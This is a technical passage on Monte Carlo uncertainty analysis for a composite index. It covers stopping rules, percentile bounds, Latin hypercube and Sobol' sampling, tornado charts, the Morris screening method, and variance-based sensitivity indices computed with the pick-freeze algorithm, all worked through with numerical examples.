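Three runs can reveal a gross problem, but they give a poor estimate of Monte Carlo error. If the results are normal, the true standard deviation between runs could be from half to six times the one calculated from three runs (with 95% confidence). With ten runs, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times. A sensible default is therefore to use ten batches of equal size and calculate both ends of the interval in each. For each end, the standard deviation of the ten values divided by $\sqrt{10}$ estimates the standard error for all the batches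 together. The published interval should come from the pooled iterations, because percentiles from small batches can be biased.

### Bounds from the sorted values

An analyst can also put limits on a percentile without knowing the density or the shape of the distribution. The number of iterations below the true percentile follows a binomial distribution, which depends only on $N$ and $p$. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) uses this to find two positions in the sorted list that enclose the true percentile with a chosen confidence. For large $N$ and 95% confidence, the positions are approximately

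$$Np \pm 1.96\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$$

With 10,000 iterations, the 97.5th percentile lies between the 9,719th and 9,781st sorted values with about 95% confidence. In the example, these values are about 78.4 and 78.9. This method requires only that the iterations be independent, and it is probably the best check available for a single run.

JCGM uses the same idea to build a cautious 95% interval. From 100,000 sorted values, the analyst takes the 2,420th and the 97,581st instead of roughly the 2,500th and 97,500th. In at least 99% of runs, this interval will contain at least 95% of the true output distribution. In the example, each end moves outwards by only about 0.07 points.

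Such bounds can also be used with very slow models. Nakayama (2014) describes "95/95" safety analyses for nuclear power plants, which need a 95% confidence interval for the 95th percentile as well as an estimate of it. The chance that all of 59 independent runs fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, so the highest of 59 values is above it with slightly more than 95% confidence. For the 97.5th percentile, 119 runs are enough. But the highest of 119 index values would on average be about 3 points above the 97.5th percentile in the example. This is acceptable for a safety limit but not for an index forecast, whose interval should be neither too narrow nor too wide.

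Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in an estimated probability for every $N$ and every distribution. It guarantees, with 95% confidence, that 18,445 iterations give any one probability to within a percentage point. Setting two standard errors equal to one percentage point gives lower estimates of 10,000 iterations for a probability of 50% and 3,600 for one of 10%. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) describes rules based on Hoeffding's inequality as simple but often conservative, particularly for small probabilities.

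### Fixed and adaptive rules

JCGM's fixed rule is to choose a number of iterations that is large compared with $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability that the interval should contain. It suggests at least

$$N = \frac{10{,}000}{1-p}$$

which is 200,000 for a 95% interval and a million for a 99% interval. In both cases about 10,000 iterations fall outside the interval, so the program has plenty of values near each end. In the example, 200,000 iterations would give each end a standard error of 0.03. That is far more accurate than an index forecast needs, but if the run takes a few seconds there is little reason to use less. JCGM adds that neither this nor any other number chosen in advance is guaranteed to be enough.

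Its alternative is an adaptive procedure, which keeps adding batches until the results are stable. For a 95% interval it works like this:

1. Run two batches of 10,000 iterations each. In each batch, calculate the mean, the standard deviation and both ends of the interval.
2. For each of these four results, calculate the standard error of its average over the batches.
3. If twice any of the four standard errors exceeds the tolerance, run another batch and repeat step 2.
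4. Otherwise stop, and calculate the final results from all iterations together.

The tolerance is half a unit in the last digit that the analyst considers meaningful in the standard deviation. If the analyst writes the standard deviation as 5, the tolerance is 0.5, and the example would almost always stop after two batches. Writing it as 5.0 lowers the tolerance to 0.05, and the example would typically need about 29 batches. JCGM recommends a fifth of the usual tolerance, here 0.1, for comparing a simulation with the linear approximation. The example's gap at the lower end is about 0.6 and the limit is 0.5, so a run uncertain by 0.5 could not show whether the gap exceeds the limit.

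The adaptive procedure has a weakness when there are only two batches. If their results are $a$ and $b$, the standard error of the average is $|a-b|/2$, so the test is passed whenever the two differ by no more than the tolerance, which sometimes happens by luck. Pantić, Burger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Adaptive Monte Carlo Procedures Using Differential Pressure Measurement Model*, ran the whole procedure 10,000 times on one measurement problem. About 7% of the runs stopped after two batches, and about 83% of those gave results outside the tolerance. Overall, the ends of the interval were accurate enough in slightly less than 90% of runs, below the procedure's target of about 95%.

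Pantić and colleagues then replaced the factor 2 with one from the t-distribution, which is 12.7 for two batches, 4.3 for three and 2.26 for ten. This raised the success rate to about 97%. The change takes one line of code and is worth making in any program that uses the adaptive procedure.

Wubbeler, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *A two-stage procedure for determining the number of trials*, had already shown that simple adaptive schemes can miss their target, and proposed fixing the total after a pilot run instead. In a procedure of this kind, the analyst runs, say, ten batches, measures the standard deviation $s_b$ of the interval's end between batches, and calculates the total number of batches as

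$$h = \left(\frac{2.26\, s_b}{\text{tolerance}}\right)^2$$

rounded up, but never fewer than the ten already run. With batches of 10,000, $s_b$ in the example would be about 0.13, and a tolerance of 0.05 would require about 37 batches. Because the program never checks whether it may stop early, lucky agreement cannot end the run.

Some models are too slow to run as many times as percentiles require. *An Approximate Monte Carlo Simulation Method for Estimating Uncertainty* (2025), on statistics from the 2020 US census, calls this number of simulations a major limitation because its algorithm takes a lot of computation. For such models, JCGM suggests running only 50 or 100 iterations, calculating the mean and standard deviation, and assuming a normal distribution. With 100 iterations of the example, each end of the interval would have a standard error of 0.85 points, compared with 1.3 using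 percentiles. This works because the example's index is nearly normal, but it would not work for the change between years 15 and 20, which is heavily skewed.

### Why a running average looks settled too early

A plot of the running average flattens whether or not the average has reached the right value, so flatness is a poor stopping rule, though many analysts use it. One more iteration changes the average by about $s/N$, while the error of the average is about $s/\sqrt{N}$. At 10,000 iterations in the example, the next draw moves the average by about 0.0005, but the average is still off by about 0.05. The plot's vertical scale makes the line look even flatter, because it has to fit the large swings of the first few iterations.

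Wu and Kawai tested a stopping rule that uses such changes. They drew from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and wanted the sample average to be within 0.1 of that mean with 95% probability. The rule stopped after 129 draws on average, and the sample average was within 0.1 of the mean in only 74.3% of 10,000 repetitions. A rule based on the estimated standard error took 431 draws on average and came within 0.1 of the mean 95.7% of the time.

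Standard errors can also mislead when the output is extremely skewed. For a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the second rule met a similar target only about 85% of the time, even when Wu and Kawai started it with 1,000 draws. A small sample from such a distribution usually contains too few of the rare large values, so both the average and its estimated error come out too low. Ratios and waiting times can be this skewed, unlike a capped index.

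Comparing the average every few hundred iterations is better than watching single draws, but it still understates the error. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025), a study of the chemistry of gas flowing out from ageing stars, increased its sample in steps of 200 up to 10,000 models. It treated that sample as sufficient because its estimates were changing by well below 1%. Over the last $m$ of $N$ iterations, an average typically changes by $\sqrt{m/(N-m)}$ times the error that remains, or one seventh of that error here. A last change of 0.1% would therefore suggest an error of about 0.7%. The sample was probably still large enough. The paper's plot also divides each line by its final value, so every line ends at 1 even if that value is wrong.

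A better plot shows several runs with different seeds on the same axes. The analyst can then see whether the lines are still far apart, even if each one is flat.

### Latin hypercube and Sobol' sampling

Random draws leave clusters and gaps, and Latin hypercube sampling removes the gaps for each input separately. The program divides each input's distribution into $N$ slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. It then shuffles the values of each input and combines them into $N$ iterations. With four iterations, one value of B would come from below 56, one from 56 to 60, one from 60 to 64 and one from above 64. For the correlated curve parameters, the program samples $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ this way and then multiplies them by the Cholesky matrix as before.

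Latin hypercube sampling almost eliminates the error from each input's separate effect on the result, but leaves the error from interactions. In the example, interactions between the separate draws cause about 3% of the index variance. Latin hypercube sampling would therefore cut the standard error of the mean to about a sixth, a reduction that would otherwise take more than 30 times as many iterations.

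Latin hypercube sampling reduces error much less at the ends of the interval than at the mean. The index exceeds its 97.5th percentile mostly when several inputs are high together, which is an interaction even if the index is a simple sum. If we treat the example's index as linear and normal, the method removes only about a quarter of the error variance there and lowers the standard error by about 12%. An analyst who sees that the mean is stable may wrongly assume that the interval is equally stable.

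Dong and Nakayama (2017), in *Quantile Estimation Using Conditional Monte Carlo and Latin Hypercube Sampling*, combine it with a technique that helps more in the tails, and find that the combination can be substantially more accurate than either method alone. Conditional Monte Carlo replaces one random input with an exact calculation. In the example, once the program has drawn everything except B, the index is normal with a standard deviation of $6(1-w)$. The probability that it lies below a value $q$ is therefore approximately

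$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi\!\left(\frac{q - w_i A_i - 60(1-w_i)}{6(1-w_i)}\right)$$

where $A_i$ and $w_i$ are the score of A and the weight in iteration $i$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The program searches for the $q$ at which this equals 0.975. By the same linear approximation, this alone would remove about three quarters of the error variance at that percentile, which is as good as running four times as many iterations.

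Sobol' sequences, a form of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, replace random points with points spread as evenly as possible across all inputs jointly. In one dimension, a sequence can begin 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875, with each new point going into a gap. The program converts each coordinate into an input value through the inverse of that input's cumulative distribution. For smooth functions of a few inputs, the error of the mean falls almost in proportion to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. PyApprox's tutorial *Practical QMC* shows that this advantage depends on the number of inputs. Jumps in the function, such as those caused by a random switch between two aggregation methods, also reduce it. Estimating a percentile involves a jump too, because each iteration is either above or below it, so the gain is again smaller at the ends of an interval than at the mean.

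The usual error formulas don't apply to Latin hypercube or Sobol' sampling. Latin hypercube draws aren't independent, so $s/\sqrt{N}$ typically overstates the error of the mean. A plain Sobol' sequence is deterministic, so running it twice gives identical results and doesn't help estimate the error. Owen (2025) points out in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* that the goal of getting an accurate result conflicts with that of estimating how accurate it is.

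The usual solution is to randomise the sequence several times while keeping the points evenly spread. Scrambling is one way to do this, and Owen (1998) reports in *Monte Carlo Extension of Quasi-Monte Carlo* that it can even improve accuracy. An analyst might run 16 scrambled sequences of 1,024 points each, take the standard deviation of the 16 results, divide it by 4 and multiply by 2.13, the t-factor for 16 repeats, to get the interval's half-width. Owen notes that such intervals have proved surprisingly reliable. The repeats make it possible to estimate the error, but if the error falls as $1/N$, the average of 16 short sequences is about four times less accurate than one sequence of 16,384 points. Latin hypercube samples also need repeats, each with a fresh set of slices and shuffles.

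If an index takes microseconds to calculate, plain random sampling with 200,000 iterations is the better choice because it is simple and its error is easy to check. The other methods are worth using when each iteration takes seconds or more.

### A stable interval can still be wrong

More iterations reduce only Monte Carlo error. If a program mistakenly draws $K$, $r$ and $t_0$ independently, its 95% interval is about 26 points wide instead of 20. With a million iterations, both ends would be stable to within 0.04 points across reruns, but the interval would still be about 6 points too wide.

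The same is true of errors in the input distributions. Crowder and Moyer criticise the draft version of JCGM's method for assuming that the analyst knows these distributions exactly. Many iterations determine the mean precisely, but if the distributions come from small samples, the result ignores part of the uncertainty. They propose a two-stage Monte Carlo procedure for such cases.

In the example, the standard deviations of the curve's parameters depend on an estimate of scatter. That estimate has only seven degrees of freedom, so it is typically off by about 27%. If the true standard deviations were that much higher, each end of the index interval would move outwards by about one point. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 iterations improves the accuracy of each end by about a tenth of a point.

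The European Environment Agency (EEA, 2019) divides the uncertainty analysis of an emission inventory into four parts: investigating the causes of uncertainty, estimating its size and the correlations between parameters, combining these estimates mathematically, and choosing what to improve. The number of iterations affects how accurately a Monte Carlo analysis combines the estimates. Once the interval is stable to half a point, an analyst's remaining time is better spent improving the estimates of uncertainty and correlation.

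## Changing one input at a time

The most common way to find out which input affects the index most is to change each input in turn, holding the others at their central values, and record the resulting index value. This method takes little computation and is easy to explain. But its ranking of the inputs depends on how far the analyst moves each one, and the ranking can be badly wrong when inputs are correlated or interact.

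### How far to move each input

A very small change in one input gives a derivative, the rate at which the index changes per unit of that input. At the example's central values, the index rises by 0.49 points per device of ceiling, 18 points per unit of weight and 23 points per unit of growth rate. The growth rate has the largest derivative only because one unit of it is 20 times its standard deviation. In *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, a guide from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Venton and Wright (2024) warn against comparing derivatives with different units and add that a large derivative matters little if the input hardly varies.

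Elasticities remove the units. An elasticity is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input:

$$E_i = \frac{\partial I}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{x_i}{I}$$

*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes a version with larger steps, in which the analyst raises each factor by, say, 10% and compares the percentage changes in the output. In the example, the elasticities are 0.57 for $K$, −0.57 for $G$, 0.43 for B, −0.27 for $t_0$, 0.14 for $r$ and 0.13 for $w$.

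These elasticities describe the formula and don't measure how uncertain the inputs are. $K$ and $G$ have elasticities of equal size and opposite sign because A's score is proportional to $K/G$. Their size, 0.57, is A's share of the index (39.1 of 69.1 points), and B's elasticity is the remaining share. If a committee fixed the goalpost $G$ at 90, its value would no longer be uncertain, but its elasticity would still be −0.57.

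The size of a percentage change also depends on where the scale starts. The midpoint is year 10, so a 10% change is one year. If the count had started ten years earlier, the midpoint would be year 20 and a 10% change would be two years. If the midpoint were written as a calendar year, a 10% change would be about two centuries. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) observe that equal percentage changes rarely reflect realistic situations. In the example, a 10% change is 0.8 standard deviations for the ceiling but 1.6 for the goalpost.

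For a ranking by uncertainty, the analyst should move each input by one standard deviation, or between the same two percentiles of its distribution. This table compares the results:

| Input | Index change for +10% | Index change for one standard deviation (size only) | Index at the input's 5th percentile | Index at its 95th percentile | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | +3.9 | 4.9 | 61.1 | 77.2 | 16.1 |
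| $B$ | +3.0 | 3.0 | 64.2 | 74.1 | 9.9 |
| $G$ | −3.6 | 2.5 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 7.9 |
| $t_0$ | −2.2 | 1.9 | 71.5 | 65.2 | 6.3 |
| $r$ | +0.9 | 1.2 | 66.9 | 70.8 | 3.9 |
| $w$ | +0.9 | 1.1 | 67.5 | 70.8 | 3.3 |

If each input is changed by the same percentage, the goalpost ranks above B and almost level with the ceiling. The ceiling looks dominant if the changes are based on each input's standard deviation or percentiles instead. If all six inputs were independent, the ceiling would account for more than half of the variance.

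### Tornado charts

A tornado chart shows each swing as a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top and a vertical line at the central result. In the example, the line is at 69.1 and the top bar, for $K$, runs from 61.1 to 77.2.

The low and high values often come from judgement. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) leaves them to the analyst's managerial judgement, and *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary entry from the health economics consultancy YHEC, specifies two "plausible but extreme values". If one expert gives the widest conceivable range and another gives a likely range, the lengths of the bars partly reflect how cautious each expert was. Using the same two percentiles for every input avoids this, and Analytica's documentation page *Tornado charts* includes this option.

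A spider plot has a line for each input and shows how the index changes as that input moves through several values. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using both charts in many cases, because a tornado diagram can summarise many inputs while a spider plot shows more about a few. The horizontal axis of a spider plot usually shows percentage changes, which creates the problem described above, but an analyst can plot percentiles instead.

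An off-centre bar in a tornado chart hints at a nonlinear relationship, so Kozlova and Yeomans slightly overstate their objection that these charts cannot detect one. The bar for $t_0$, for example, extends 3.9 points below the central value and only 2.4 above it. But if an index peaked halfway between an input's low and high values, that input's bar could have almost no length, even though the input mattered a lot.

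### Combinations that the data rule out

The long bar for $K$ is misleading. At its upper end, the ceiling is 96 while the growth rate and the midpoint stay at their best-fitting values. That curve gives 48 devices in year 10, but the analyst measured about 40.

The covariance matrix of the fit shows how implausible this is. If the analyst knew that $r$ was exactly 0.4 and $t_0$ exactly 10, the standard deviation of the ceiling would be 5.3 instead of 10. The upper end of the bar is therefore about three of these smaller standard deviations from the best fit, although the chart shows it as a 95th percentile.

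Given the correlations in the fit, a ceiling of 90 corresponds to an expected growth rate of 0.365 and an expected midpoint of 10.8. Changing all three parameters together raises the index by 2.0 points, compared with 4.9 when only the ceiling changes. A ceiling of 70, with the other two parameters at their expected values for that ceiling, lowers the index by 3.1 points.

Together, the three parameters of A's curve contribute a standard deviation of 3.0 to the index, the same as the forecast of B, so the choice of which to research should depend on which is cheaper to improve. Following the first ranking would instead put the whole research budget into A's curve.

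The analyst can solve this by treating the curve as a single input. The analyst takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated number of devices in year 15 and draws one bar for the curve. This bar is about 9.8 points long, compared with 9.9 for B. The chart no longer separates the three parameters, but this is a small loss because better data on A would improve all three estimates.

*8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that a single draw might produce an unrealistic system when all inputs vary at once. Drawing correlated inputs jointly largely prevents this.

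### The geometric objection

Even with independent inputs, one-at-a-time designs leave most combinations untested. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offer a geometric proof. Suppose the range of each input is one side of a cube, with the central values in the middle. Moving one input to its limit leads to the centre of a face, and no such move ever reaches a corner. All the tested points therefore lie within the sphere that just touches the faces. With $k$ inputs, the sphere fills this share of the cube:

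$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2+1)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 52% for three inputs, 8% for six and about 0.25% for ten. These shares overstate how much of the input space is tested, because the tested points lie on a few lines through the centre of the sphere and do not fill it.

The sphere's volume shows how much of the input space is untested, but not whether the index behaves differently there. For example, eleven runs fully determine a weighted sum of ten inputs, however small the sphere is. In a short summary for general readers, Saltelli (2016) therefore goes too far when he compares this method to "total blindness" about what the model does when all inputs can move.

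With ten independent uniform inputs, 99.75% of the random draws fall outside the sphere that contains all the one-at-a-time points. Applying a one-at-a-time ranking to those draws assumes that each input's effect stays the same when the other inputs change.

A cap on scores can break the assumption that separate effects add up. In year 25, A's central score is 88.7. Raising the ceiling from 80 to 90 takes it to 99.8, and lowering the goalpost from 90 to 81 takes it to 98.5. Both scores are below a cap of 100, so adding the separate effects gives a combined gain of 20.9 points. Making both changes would give 110.8, which the cap cuts to 100, so the actual gain is 11.3 points.

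One-at-a-time results are also a poor basis for an interval. Some analysts report the lowest and highest results as the uncertainty of the output. In the example, with a single bar for the curve, that range would be 64 to 74, while the simulated 90% interval is about 60 to 77.

### How common the method is

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 subject areas. Of these, 34% used a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and 41% used a global one, which varies inputs together or repeats single changes from many starting points. The other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the type clear. Only 7% of the models were clearly linear.

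The abstract gives a higher figure, 42%, which matches the total over all subject areas (215 of the 512 analyses whose type was clear). That total counts papers with several subjects more than once, so 34% is the better figure for the share of papers.

The method is more common in research on real options, which values the flexibility to delay or change an investment. Kozlova and Yeomans found it in 66% of 131 papers. Another 22% changed two inputs at a time, which reveals interactions between pairs but takes 15 analyses for six inputs and 45 for ten. Only four papers used a global method. Both reviews searched for papers that mention sensitivity analysis, so they exclude the many models published without one.

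In medicine, Saltelli and colleagues often found a proper Monte Carlo analysis of uncertainty alongside a tornado chart of sensitivities, which changes one input at a time. They suggest this method persists partly because any change in the output must come from the input that moved, and partly because a model is less likely to crash near its central values. They see crashes as a reason for varying all the inputs together, because a crash exposes errors in the program. They also cite the economist Edward Leamer's suspicion that some modellers avoid global methods because an honest uncertainty interval would be inconveniently wide.

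### When one at a time is enough

Changing one input at a time is well justified when the index is nearly additive, meaning close to a sum of separate functions of each input. The effect of moving one input is then nearly the same whatever the values of the others, and if the inputs are independent, their contributions to the variance of the index roughly add up to the total. Venton and Wright call derivatives "entirely adequate" for a linear function. They also mention the principle that single inputs and simple interactions dominate most physical systems, but warn that there is no easy way to tell whether this holds for a complicated model.

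For an index that the analyst has already simulated, there are two easy checks. The first compares the sum of the squared one-standard-deviation effects with the simulated variance. With the curve as one input, the sum for the example is

$$3.0^2 + 3.0^2 + 2.5^2 + 1.1^2 \approx 25$$

and the simulated variance is about 26. With $K$, $r$ and $t_0$ as separate inputs, the sum would be 45, which would reveal that the ranking ignores strong correlations. A sum far below the simulated variance suggests interactions or strong curvature.

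Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this check, so the analyst should also test some corners. If the number of devices, the goalpost, B and the weight all move by one standard deviation in the favourable direction, the index rises by 10.2 points, compared with 9.7 when the four separate changes are added up. In the unfavourable direction, it falls by 9.0 points, compared with 9.4.

These gaps of about 5% are too small to affect the main conclusions, so a tornado chart with one bar for the curve is adequate for the example in year 15. It takes only nine calculations after the simulation. The same kind of chart would not be adequate for year 25 with a cap. One-at-a-time changes also suit discrete choices, such as the switch to a geometric average, and the audit of the Global Innovation Index includes checks of this kind.

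### The Morris method

Max Morris proposed a compromise between one central point and a full global analysis. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, still changes one input at a time, but repeats this from many random starting points. For each input, the program calculates elementary effects:

$$d_i = \frac{I(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_k) - I(x_1, \dots, x_k)}{\Delta}$$

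The inputs are on a common scale from 0 to 1, usually their percentiles, and each can take a few fixed levels. The program works like this:

1. Pick a random level for every input and calculate the index.
2. Move one input by $\Delta$ and calculate the index again.
3. Leave that input at its new level and move another, in random order, until every input has moved once.
4. Start again from a new random point, and repeat this $R$ times.

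Each path takes $k+1$ runs and gives one elementary effect for each of the $k$ inputs, so $R$ paths take $R(k+1)$ runs. According to AFRY, an engineering consultancy, four levels and ten paths have worked well in practice. The levels must exclude the 0th and 100th percentiles, because a normal distribution has no finite value there.

The index for a single year depends on $K$, $r$ and $t_0$ only through the number of devices, so the example has four independent inputs. With levels at the 5th, 35th, 65th and 95th percentiles and steps of two levels, one path might look like this:

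| Step | Devices | $G$ | $B$ | $w$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 68.4 | 93 | 50.1 | 0.47 | 61.1 |
| Raise $B$ | 68.4 | 93 | 62.3 | 0.47 | 67.6 |
| Raise $w$ | 68.4 | 93 | 62.3 | 0.59 | 68.9 |
| Raise devices | 79.2 | 93 | 62.3 | 0.59 | 75.8 |
| Lower $G$ | 79.2 | 81 | 62.3 | 0.59 | 83.3 |

At this starting point, increasing the weight on A raises the index by 1.3 points. At a starting point with 61.7 devices, a goalpost of 99 and a B of 69.9, the same increase would lower the index by 0.9 points, because A's score would be below B's. A design with only one starting point cannot show this change of sign.

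Morris summarised the elementary effects of each input by their mean and standard deviation. A large standard deviation means the effect depends on where the path starts, because of curvature or interactions. The mean can be near zero even for an important input if positive and negative effects cancel out. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) therefore uses the mean of the absolute values, $\mu^*$.

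Over all possible starting points in the example, the effects have these sizes, in index points per step:

| Input | Mean absolute change | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in year 15 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| $B$ | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| $G$ | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| $w$ | 2.3 | 1.4 |

(Dividing by $\Delta$ would multiply every figure by the same number.) The curve and B are tied again. The weight has the smallest effect, but that effect has the largest standard deviation because it depends on the gap between the two scores. Estimating this table with ten paths would take 50 runs.

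Campolongo and colleagues tested the Morris method on a model of how a sulphur gas reacts in the atmosphere. The model had 56 uncertain inputs and took one to five minutes per run. Ten paths took 570 runs, or between 10 and 48 hours of computing. They estimated that calculating each input's share of the variance would have taken at least 5,700 runs. To check the ranking, they ran a variance-based analysis on two groups of inputs and found that the 14 inputs the Morris method ranked lowest accounted for less than 1% of the variance of every output. The modellers could therefore fix those inputs at any plausible value.

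They also improved the choice of paths by generating 500 to 1,000 candidates and keeping the ten most spread out, which covers the inputs' ranges better without extra runs of the model.

Inputs need a common scale before an analyst compares their effects. Pujol and Weber strongly recommend the scaling option in their documentation for the R function *morris* when inputs differ in size. AFRY notes that the standard design cannot handle correlated inputs. An analyst can combine these into one input, as with the number of devices here, or vary the independent normal numbers $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ from which the program calculates $K$, $r$ and $t_0$. In the second case, the effects are those of the three random numbers, and the analyst should include them in the ranking only as a group.

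The Morris method ranks inputs but does not divide the variance among them. It is most useful when an index has dozens of uncertain inputs or a slow model, because it can identify inputs to leave out of an analysis that requires more computation. For an index that takes microseconds to calculate, the analyst can skip the Morris method and estimate the variance shares directly.

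## Dividing the output variance among the inputs

If the inputs are independent, the variance of an index splits exactly into parts due to single inputs and parts due to inputs acting together. The split uses the whole distribution of every input, so unlike a tornado chart, it doesn't depend on a central point or a step size. In the example, with $K$, $r$ and $t_0$ treated as one input, the approximate shares are 36% for the forecast of B, 35% for A's curve, 25% for the goalpost and 4% for the weight.

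### First-order and total-order indices

Suppose the analyst learned the true value of one input. This would usually reduce the variance of the index, but by how much depends on the value. In the example the standard deviation of the index is 5.0. If the weight turned out to be 0.4, it would fall to 4.8, but if the weight turned out to be 0.6, it would rise to 5.2. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to an R package for sensitivity analysis, solve this by averaging the remaining variance over all possible values of the input. For an index $y$ and an input $x_i$,

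$$V(y) = V[E(y \mid x_i)] + E[V(y \mid x_i)]$$

Here $E(y \mid x_i)$ is the mean of the index when $x_i$ has a given value and all other inputs vary. The last term is the variance that remains, on average, once $x_i$ is known. The other term on the right is therefore the variance expected to disappear, and dividing it by the total gives the first-order index:

$$S_i = \frac{V[E(y \mid x_i)]}{V(y)}$$

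To see where interactions come from, hold A's score at 78.3 and let only the weight and B vary. The index can then be written as

$$I = 69.1 + 18.3\,(w - 0.5) + 0.5\,(B - 60) - (w - 0.5)(B - 60)$$

The last three terms have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated, because $w$ and $B$ are independent. Their variances therefore add, with 1.12 from the weight, 9.00 from B and 0.12 from the product. The product is the interaction term, which exists because a change in the weight has a larger effect when B is far from A's score. The first-order indices are 0.11 for the weight and 0.88 for B, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.01.

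The same construction works for any number of independent inputs, as long as the output has a finite variance:

$$V(y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{12\dots k}$$

With $k$ inputs there are $2^k - 1$ terms, or 1,023 for ten inputs, as Puy and colleagues point out. Analysts rarely estimate all of them. They usually calculate the total-order index instead, which adds up every term that involves a given input:

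$$T_i = \frac{E[V(y \mid x_{\sim i})]}{V(y)}$$

The symbol $x_{\sim i}$ means all inputs except $x_i$, so $T_i$ is the share of variance expected to remain if only $x_i$ were still unknown. In the calculation with two inputs, the weight's total-order index is 0.12. First-order indices add up to 1 if there are no interactions and to less than 1 if there are. Total-order indices add up to 1 or more, because they count each interaction once for every input in it.

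### What to measure and what to fix

The first-order index shows which input to investigate next. If the analyst could learn B exactly, the standard deviation of the composite index would fall from 5.0 to about 4.0 on average. But most research only reduces an error. Halving the standard deviation of B would remove three quarters of B's variance, or 27% of the total. Settling the goalpost would remove 25%, so a committee decision could narrow the forecast about as much as a large research project on B.

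The total-order index shows which inputs the analyst can fix at a constant value. A low first-order index isn't enough to justify fixing an input. Suppose B had the same mean score as A, and the weight could be anything from 0 to 1. The weight's first-order index would be zero, because changing the weight would not change the average output. Its total-order index would be about 0.25, because the two scores differ in any single iteration, so changing the weight would change the output.

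Puy and colleagues give a stronger example. They simulated a population that grows towards a ceiling in discrete steps, with an uncertain growth rate, ceiling and starting population. The growth rate had a first-order index of 0.03 and a total-order index of 0.76. An interaction between the growth rate and the starting population caused 67% of the variance. When the growth rate is above 2, this model overshoots the ceiling and oscillates, so the starting population still matters after 20 steps. The continuous logistic curve in the example doesn't oscillate, so it wouldn't have this interaction.

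A small total-order index can correspond to a visible effect because variance is in squared units. An index of 0.01 corresponds to a tenth of the output's standard deviation, or half a point in the example. With all inputs varying, the weight's total-order index is about 0.05. Fixing the weight at 0.5 hardly changes the interval, but fixing it at 0.4 lowers the central result by 1.8 points. An input with a low total-order index should therefore be fixed at its central value, unless the index is practically zero.

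### The pick-freeze algorithm

A direct calculation of $S_i$ would need one simulation inside another, with many values of $x_i$ and a full set of iterations for each. The pick-freeze method avoids this by comparing pairs of iterations that have some inputs in common:

1. Draw a matrix $P$ with $N$ rows and one column for each independent input. Draw a second matrix $Q$ of the same size, independently of the first.
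2. Calculate the index for every row of both matrices.
3. Copy $P$, replace the column of input $i$ with the same column from $Q$, and call the result $P^{(i)}$. Calculate the index for every row.
4. Repeat step 3 for each input.
5. Calculate the mean and variance of the $2N$ index values from $P$ and $Q$, and subtract the mean from all the index values.
6. Calculate both sensitivity indices for each input.

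(Most software calls the matrices A and B, but in the example these letters stand for the components.) With $f(P)_j$ for the index value of row $j$ of $P$, the formulas are

$$S_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(Q)_j\left[f(P^{(i)})_j - f(P)_j\right]}{V(y)}$$

$$T_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[f(P)_j - f(P^{(i)})_j\right]^2}{V(y)}$$

Saltelli, Annoni and colleagues (2010), in *Variance based sensitivity analysis of model output*, proposed the formula for $S_i$, and Jansen published the one for $T_i$ in 1999. Here is one row of the calculation, using the two draws from the introduction as the rows of $P$ and $Q$:

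| Row | Devices | $G$ | $B$ | $w$ | Index | Half the squared difference from $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 71.9 | 93 | 57 | 0.46 | 66.3 | |
| $Q$ | 67.0 | 84 | 65 | 0.53 | 72.8 | |
| $P$ with the curve from $Q$ | 67.0 | 93 | 57 | 0.46 | 63.9 | 2.9 |
| $P$ with $G$ from $Q$ | 71.9 | 84 | 57 | 0.46 | 70.2 | 7.3 |
| $P$ with $B$ from $Q$ | 71.9 | 93 | 65 | 0.46 | 70.7 | 9.3 |
| $P$ with $w$ from $Q$ | 71.9 | 93 | 57 | 0.53 | 67.8 | 1.0 |

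The rows $P$ and $P^{(i)}$ differ only in input $i$. On average, half the squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance, so the last column estimates the variance that input $i$ causes when everything else is fixed. Over many rows, that column averages about 9 for B and 1.3 for the weight. The rows $Q$ and $P^{(i)}$ share only input $i$, so if their index values tend to be high together, that input must be the cause. The covariance of these index values is the numerator of $S_i$.

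Subtracting the mean in step 5 is easy to forget. Without it, the first-order estimates are still right on average but much noisier, because each difference is multiplied by an index value of about 69 instead of a deviation of about 5. With 1,000 rows, B's first-order index would have a standard error of about 0.36 without the subtraction and about 0.03 with it.

The method needs $N(k+2)$ runs for $N$ rows and $k$ uncertain inputs. With the example's four inputs, 10,000 rows require 60,000 runs, which is a trivial amount of computation. A slower index can take much longer. If each run took as long as it does for the index in the COINr guide, 1,000 rows with three uncertain choices would require 5,000 runs and take about half an hour.

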